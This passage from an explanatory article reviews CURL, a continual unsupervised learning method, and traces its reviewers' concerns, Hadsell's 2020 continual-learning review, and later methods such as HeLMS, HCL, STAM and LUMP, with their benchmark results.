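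CURL scored 1.35 points higher than deep generative replay, the most similar method, and came within two points of iCARL, which scored higher but keeps a selection of real images from earlier classes. Generative replay is meant to avoid storing images, so CURL's result against iCARL is good. Its margin over deep generative replay is too small to show that using a mixture in the latent space caused the improvement.

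The supervised version also drops much of what was new about CURL. It adds components according to the class labels instead of how well the model fits an image, and it takes snapshots at the ends of tasks. It therefore doesn't use the threshold and buffer that task-agnostic learning depends on. Its 92.59% result measures the generative model and its replay under favourable conditions.

### What the reviewers wanted

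The reviewer who objected to the Omniglot results described the paper's main contribution as empirical and found too few comparisons with other methods. Apart from the k-NN benchmark with the larger latent space, the unsupervised experiments compared CURL only with versions of itself. The reviewer accepted that no published method fitted the setting exactly, but wanted a comparison with at least a simple clustering technique, such as hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging or splitting them.

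The reviewer's request is fair, because comparing CURL with and without expansion shows that expansion helps but not how far 57.76% with 35 components is from what a much cruder method would achieve. The strong result for raw pixels suggests that a crude method might do quite well on MNIST. That result only partly answers the request, because it is a k-NN error, which relies on labelled neighbours, and the reviewer was asking about clusters. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer wrote that it had cleared up some of the concerns and voted to accept the paper.

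The paper's other two reviewers were easier to satisfy. One judged the claims "well supported by experimental results" but asked whether Rao and colleagues had tried a slightly more complex dataset, such as CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes. The other noted that the algorithm had no theoretical guarantee but thought the experiments made up for it, and found the comparisons with other methods honest.

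The meta-review, which explains the conference's decision, rated the paper's novelty as high. Its one criticism of the evidence was that experiments on larger-scale data would strengthen the paper. Scale matters because generative replay depends on a decoder that can produce convincing images of everything the model has learned, and a small white digit on a black background is about the easiest image to produce.

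## Later tests, successors and Hadsell's agenda, 2020 to 2026

A year after CURL, Hadsell reviewed continual learning research with three of her CURL co-authors, Rao, Rusu and Pascanu. *Embracing Change* (Hadsell, Rao et al., 2020) sets out what a continual learner should be able to do and compares the main ways of building one.

### The goals in *Embracing Change*

The review lists seven goals for a continual learner. The learner should need little access to old data, grow little, forget little, quickly adapt to new tasks and recover old ones, and keep its ability to learn. Learning one task should also help with related earlier and later tasks. The seventh goal is to do all this without task labels or boundaries.

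These goals conflict because a network of fixed size cannot remember an endless sequence of tasks perfectly. Hadsell and colleagues therefore suggest that some forgetting is acceptable if the learner can regain a lost skill from a little new experience. Their example is a household robot that learns to wash dishes, then to tidy, then to do laundry. They make an exception for lessons about dangerous or rare events, such as not touching a hot stove. Because the right balance depends on the application, they call for more realistic test settings.

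CURL does well on several of these goals. It stores no old images for replay, grows by a fraction of a percent with each new component and can run without task information. But the 2019 experiments did not measure speed of recovery, or how fast the model would relearn a digit it had partly forgotten.

In the review, Hadsell and colleagues sort existing methods into four families. Gradient-based methods, such as elastic weight consolidation, protect important weights, but they expect these to fail when tasks are numerous or diverse. Modular methods, such as progressive networks, give tasks separate parts of a network. Memory methods replay old experience, which is very effective at reducing forgetting but scales poorly if the learner has to store everything. Meta-learning trains the learning procedure itself on many sequences of tasks, but it needs a lot of computing power and people still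 have to design the training tasks. Hadsell and colleagues expect that a combination of strategies will be necessary. They are most enthusiastic about modularity, which they call "a pragmatic yet powerful means to solve continual learning" when it is combined with sparse activity and a hierarchy of skills.

CURL is cited once, among the memory methods that generate their replay data. In her lecture, Hadsell groups it with deep generative replay under the heading "more biologically plausible", since an animal is unlikely to keep perfect copies of what it has seen. Both texts classify CURL by its replay. Its other half, the rule for adding components, would also fit the modular family, and expansion produced the clearest gain in the 2019 experiments.

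One open question in the review, how a generative model that learns slowly can form memories fast enough, applies directly to CURL. In the 2019 experiments, each digit stayed in the stream for about 10,000 training steps. A robot might see an object for only a few seconds, and CURL's decoder could not replay an object it had never learned to generate.

Hadsell and colleagues end the review by cautioning that an initial assessment of a model's safety may not stay valid if the model keeps changing after deployment. They add that continual learning methods could also reduce this risk, for example through architectures that never violate certain rules.

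### From digits to robot skills

The CURL paper had named reinforcement learning as a next step. Rao, Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) applied a similar model to it in *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies*, with Hadsell again as last author. Their method, HeLMS, learns from recordings of a simulated robot arm stacking coloured objects. A discrete variable $y$ selects a skill, a continuous variable $z$ sets how the arm carries it out, and a low-level controller turns $z$ into movements. With five skills, the model separated lifting, reaching for the red object and grasping without labels for these behaviours.

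HeLMS's training objective closely resembles CURL's, but the network reconstructs the robot's actions instead of an image. HeLMS also makes each skill depend on the previous one, so the arm tends to continue what it is doing. The paper does not cite CURL, so any direct influence is a guess.

The skills helped most when rewards were rare. In a stacking task that gave a reward only for a finished stack, HeLMS was the only method tested that earned any reward. The arm could choose among skills such as grasping, which brought it to useful positions that random joint movements almost never produced. A version with only the discrete variable learned faster than one with only the continuous variable, but on difficult objects the full model did clearly better than either. HeLMS did worse than its strongest competitor on one set of objects, where the arm often had to turn the lower object first, a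 movement that was uncommon in the recordings.

HeLMS leaves out the continual part of CURL. It fixes the number of skills at five or ten, trains on recordings completed beforehand, and has neither expansion nor generative replay. When the robot moves to a new task, freezing the low-level controller preserves what it learned, much as freezing old columns does in progressive networks. The experiments support using a latent mixture for control but provide no evidence about forgetting in a changing data stream.

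### HCL and the doubt about likelihood

*Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models* (Kirichenko, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2021) contains the fullest later test of CURL. Rao and Pascanu co-wrote both papers, so CURL is less likely to have been badly configured in the test. The 2021 paper proposes a rival method, Hybrid Continual Learning (HCL), which learns to classify labelled images while the type of image changes.

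HCL replaces the variational autoencoder with a normalizing flow, a network $f$ that converts an image $x$ into a latent vector of the same size and can run exactly in reverse. Because nothing is lost on the way, the model can compute the probability density of an image instead of a lower bound:

$$p(x) = p_Z\big(f(x)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first factor is the density of the latent vector, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Each class in each task has its own Gaussian in the latent space. To classify an image, HCL adds up each class's densities over all tasks and picks the class with the highest total.

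Kirichenko and colleagues also question the signal CURL uses to detect new data, concluding that the likelihood of a variational autoencoder may be an unreliable sign of a new task. CURL sets an image aside when its ELBO is low. But in a 2019 study co-authored by Teh, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. A model with CURL's rule could receive a stream of such digits without any of them entering the buffer, and it would then neither expand nor take a snapshot.

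Normalizing flows had failed in the same way, so changing the model is not enough. HCL uses a different test. For each task it tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a statistic $S$, such as the log-likelihood, over the last 100 batches. It reports a change when a new batch $B$ satisfies

$$|S(B) - \mu| > \lambda\sigma$$

with $\lambda = 5$. The test therefore catches likelihoods that are suspiciously high as well as those that are too low. If the batch looks typical of an earlier task, HCL returns to that task, and otherwise it creates new Gaussians. Labels help too, because the model judges how well an image fits its stated class, and images from a new task will often fit badly.

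HCL detected every task change in the benchmarks, including the switch from clothing to digits. It sometimes also reported a change that had not happened, and lowering $\lambda$ to 3 produced more of these false alarms. Like CURL's threshold, $\lambda$ is a sensitivity setting that someone must choose. The experiments did not measure how often CURL's rule misses a new task. The objection to that rule is well founded but rests on results from other models.

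To prevent forgetting, HCL generates old images from a snapshot, as CURL does, and can use them in two ways. The first is ordinary generative replay, which trains the current model to give those images a high likelihood. The second is functional regularisation, which penalises the current flow for moving an image away from the place where the snapshot put it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}} = \big\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_{\text{prev}}}(x)\big\|^2$$

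Functional regularisation is stricter than replay, which only requires the image to land somewhere in a dense region. It resembles SMGR, the CURL variant that tied each replayed image to its old component. SMGR did worse than plain replay, but functional regularisation usually did better. A plausible reason is that HCL's Gaussians come from true labels, so functional regularisation preserves fewer mistakes.

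### How CURL scored against HCL

Kirichenko and colleagues tested CURL in a setting it was not designed for. They used its supervised version, which assigns one component to each class label, and kept the same labels from task to task. In split MNIST, for example, the first label meant 0 in the first task, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. CURL had to fit all five even digits into one Gaussian component, although its unsupervised version could have added components for them. Because the labels did not indicate when the task changed, the researchers specified when CURL should take its snapshots.

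The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. For the two CIFAR photograph datasets, the inputs were embeddings, which are lists of features extracted beforehand by a network trained on a much larger photo collection.

| Method | Told when tasks change | Split MNIST | CIFAR-10 embeddings | CIFAR-100 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL, supervised | Yes | 93.23% | 88.03% | 24.11% |
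| HCL, functional regularisation | Yes | 97.17% | 96.44% | 63.85% |
| HCL, functional regularisation | No | 95.33% | 96.25% | 63.06% |
| HCL, generative replay | No | 93.52% | 94.06% | 55.53% |
| Replay of stored data | Yes | 96.02% | 95.75% | 71.19% |

HCL performed almost as well when it had to detect task changes itself. On split MNIST, CURL did about as well as the version of HCL that used generative replay and received no task information. The 0.3-point gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs.

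CURL failed on CIFAR-100, reaching 82.68% on the last of the ten tasks but only 11.62% on the first and 3.34% on the second, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Functional regularisation explains little of the gap between HCL and CURL, because HCL with generative replay also scored more than twice as high as CURL. The remaining explanations are HCL's flow and its separate Gaussians for each task, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a single Gaussian per label is too simple when a class looks different in every task. The result is strong evidence against using supervised CURL in this way, but much weaker evidence about the unsupervised method, because its expansion rule was switched off in the test.

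Replay of stored data beat every version of HCL on CIFAR-100, though by the end it was keeping a fifth of the whole dataset.

Lee and colleagues published another successor, CN-DPM, in 2020. Like CURL, it adds components as unfamiliar data arrive, but it gives each one its own network instead of a shared encoder and decoder. New data are therefore less likely to overwrite old knowledge, but the model grows much faster. CN-DPM also relies on the likelihood of a variational autoencoder to detect new data, so the doubt about CURL's signal applies to it too.

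### Learning in a single pass

Smith and colleagues object that CURL does not have to learn in a single pass. It trains by gradient descent, which improves a network in many small steps and usually goes through the data repeatedly. They consider this unlike the way animals learn.

Their alternative, STAM (Self-Taught Associative Memory), uses clustering instead of a neural network. It cuts each image into overlapping patches of several sizes and compares each patch $x$ with a collection of typical patches, called centroids. The nearest centroid $c$ then moves a little towards the new patch:

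$$c \leftarrow \alpha x + (1-\alpha)c$$

If a patch is further from its nearest centroid than 95% of patches usually are, STAM creates a new centroid. This threshold adjusts to the data, while CURL's is fixed. About one patch in twenty will count as new even when the data hasn't changed. STAM therefore keeps new centroids in a small short-term memory and copies them to long-term memory only after repeated use. Long-term centroids never change, so new data cannot overwrite them.

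On MNIST, with digits arriving two classes at a time and only ten labelled examples per class for the final classifier, STAM beat two neural networks and lost little accuracy as classes accumulated. When Smith and colleagues removed the long-term memory, accuracy dropped from the third pair of digits onwards. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, STAM's lead in classification was small, and one of the networks produced clearly better clusters. The comparison favoured STAM in one respect, because the networks were also limited to a single pass through the data, which suits them badly. Smith and colleagues did not include CURL in the comparison and left that test for later work.

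The HCL experiments partly answer the objection, because Kirichenko and colleagues also ran their methods with one pass over each task. On CIFAR-10 embeddings, supervised CURL scored 89.58%, slightly above its result after fifteen passes. On CIFAR-100 embeddings, it fell from 24.11% to 18.54%. So CURL can learn something useful in a single pass, at least with labels and ready-made features. Learning to generate images from raw pixels is harder, and the objection probably applies more strongly there.

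### The move to self-supervised learning

By 2021 many researchers were learning representations without a decoder. Madaan, Yoon and colleagues applied this approach to changing data in *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021). They described CURL as "not scalable for high-resolution tasks" and attributed this to its simple fully connected networks and its replay. They also pointed out that its experiments were limited to grey-scale characters, and they criticised STAM in similar terms.

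SimSiam, one of the methods they built on, makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains a network to give both similar representations. The network doesn't have to reproduce the image, so it can ignore details such as the exact texture of a background. SimSiam belongs to a family of methods that grew out of contrastive learning, in which a network also learns to push the representations of different images apart. SimSiam omits that step and instead blocks part of the training signal to prevent the network from giving every image the same representation.

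Without a decoder, however, the model cannot generate old images. Madaan and colleagues' own method, LUMP (Lifelong Unsupervised Mixup), goes back to storing some real ones. It blends each current image with a randomly chosen stored image, pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_{\text{current}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{stored}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. SimSiam then trains on the blended image, which combines old and new data. The blending needs no task labels or boundaries, although the experiments used a series of separate tasks.

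Madaan and colleagues scored the methods with a nearest-neighbour classifier, similar to the k-NN measure in the CURL paper. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training method | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, no protection | 82.87% | 61.08% | 53.10% |
| With labels, best replay method on CIFAR | 91.35% | 79.52% | 68.03% |
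| SimSiam, no protection | 90.11% | 75.42% | 71.07% |
| SimSiam with LUMP | 91.00% | 82.30% | 76.66% |
| SimSiam, all tasks at once | 95.76% | 86.31% | 82.89% |

These results are not comparable with those for HCL, which used ready-made features and larger CIFAR-100 tasks. Most surprisingly, when SimSiam was trained on CIFAR-100 without any protection against forgetting, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 10 points from its peak, compared with 31 points for training with labels. LUMP reduced the drop to about 5 points, but on CIFAR-10 a penalty on weight changes did better, reaching 92.75% accuracy.

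Labels still gave better results when all the tasks were available at once, so learning without them was better only when tasks came in sequence. Madaan and colleagues suspect that a network trained without labels learns more general features that remain useful when the task changes. The 2019 CURL paper contained a similar hunch, that a learner without labels must capture all the fundamental properties of its data. LUMP's results support that hunch, though its method is very different from CURL's.

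Madaan and colleagues did not test CURL, so their results do not show how it would perform on photographs. Their criticism is reasonable given CURL's design, and a NeurIPS reviewer had already asked for more complex data. LUMP also solves a smaller problem than CURL, because it produces a representation but no clusters and cannot detect when something new has arrived.

### Hadsell's wider agenda

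*Embracing Change* gives a reason to study forgetting besides the needs of robots, and it applies even when the data never change. A network learns most examples in a dataset quickly, but i.i.d. training has to keep presenting them because training on only the harder examples would make the network forget the easy ones. Hadsell and colleagues argue that a network could learn far more efficiently if it retained the easy examples without this repetition.

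In her lecture, Hadsell, then DeepMind's director of robotics, also discussed the opposite problem to forgetting. Neural networks learn well partly because researchers choose their starting weights carefully, but a system that learns continually starts each new task with the weights left by earlier ones. She cited early signs that this makes networks more likely to memorise examples and, in extreme cases, leaves them unable to learn anything new. CURL's shared encoder and decoder could face this problem too, but 100,000 steps on ten digits were probably too few to reveal it.

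Hadsell is now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where she co-leads the Frontier AI unit.
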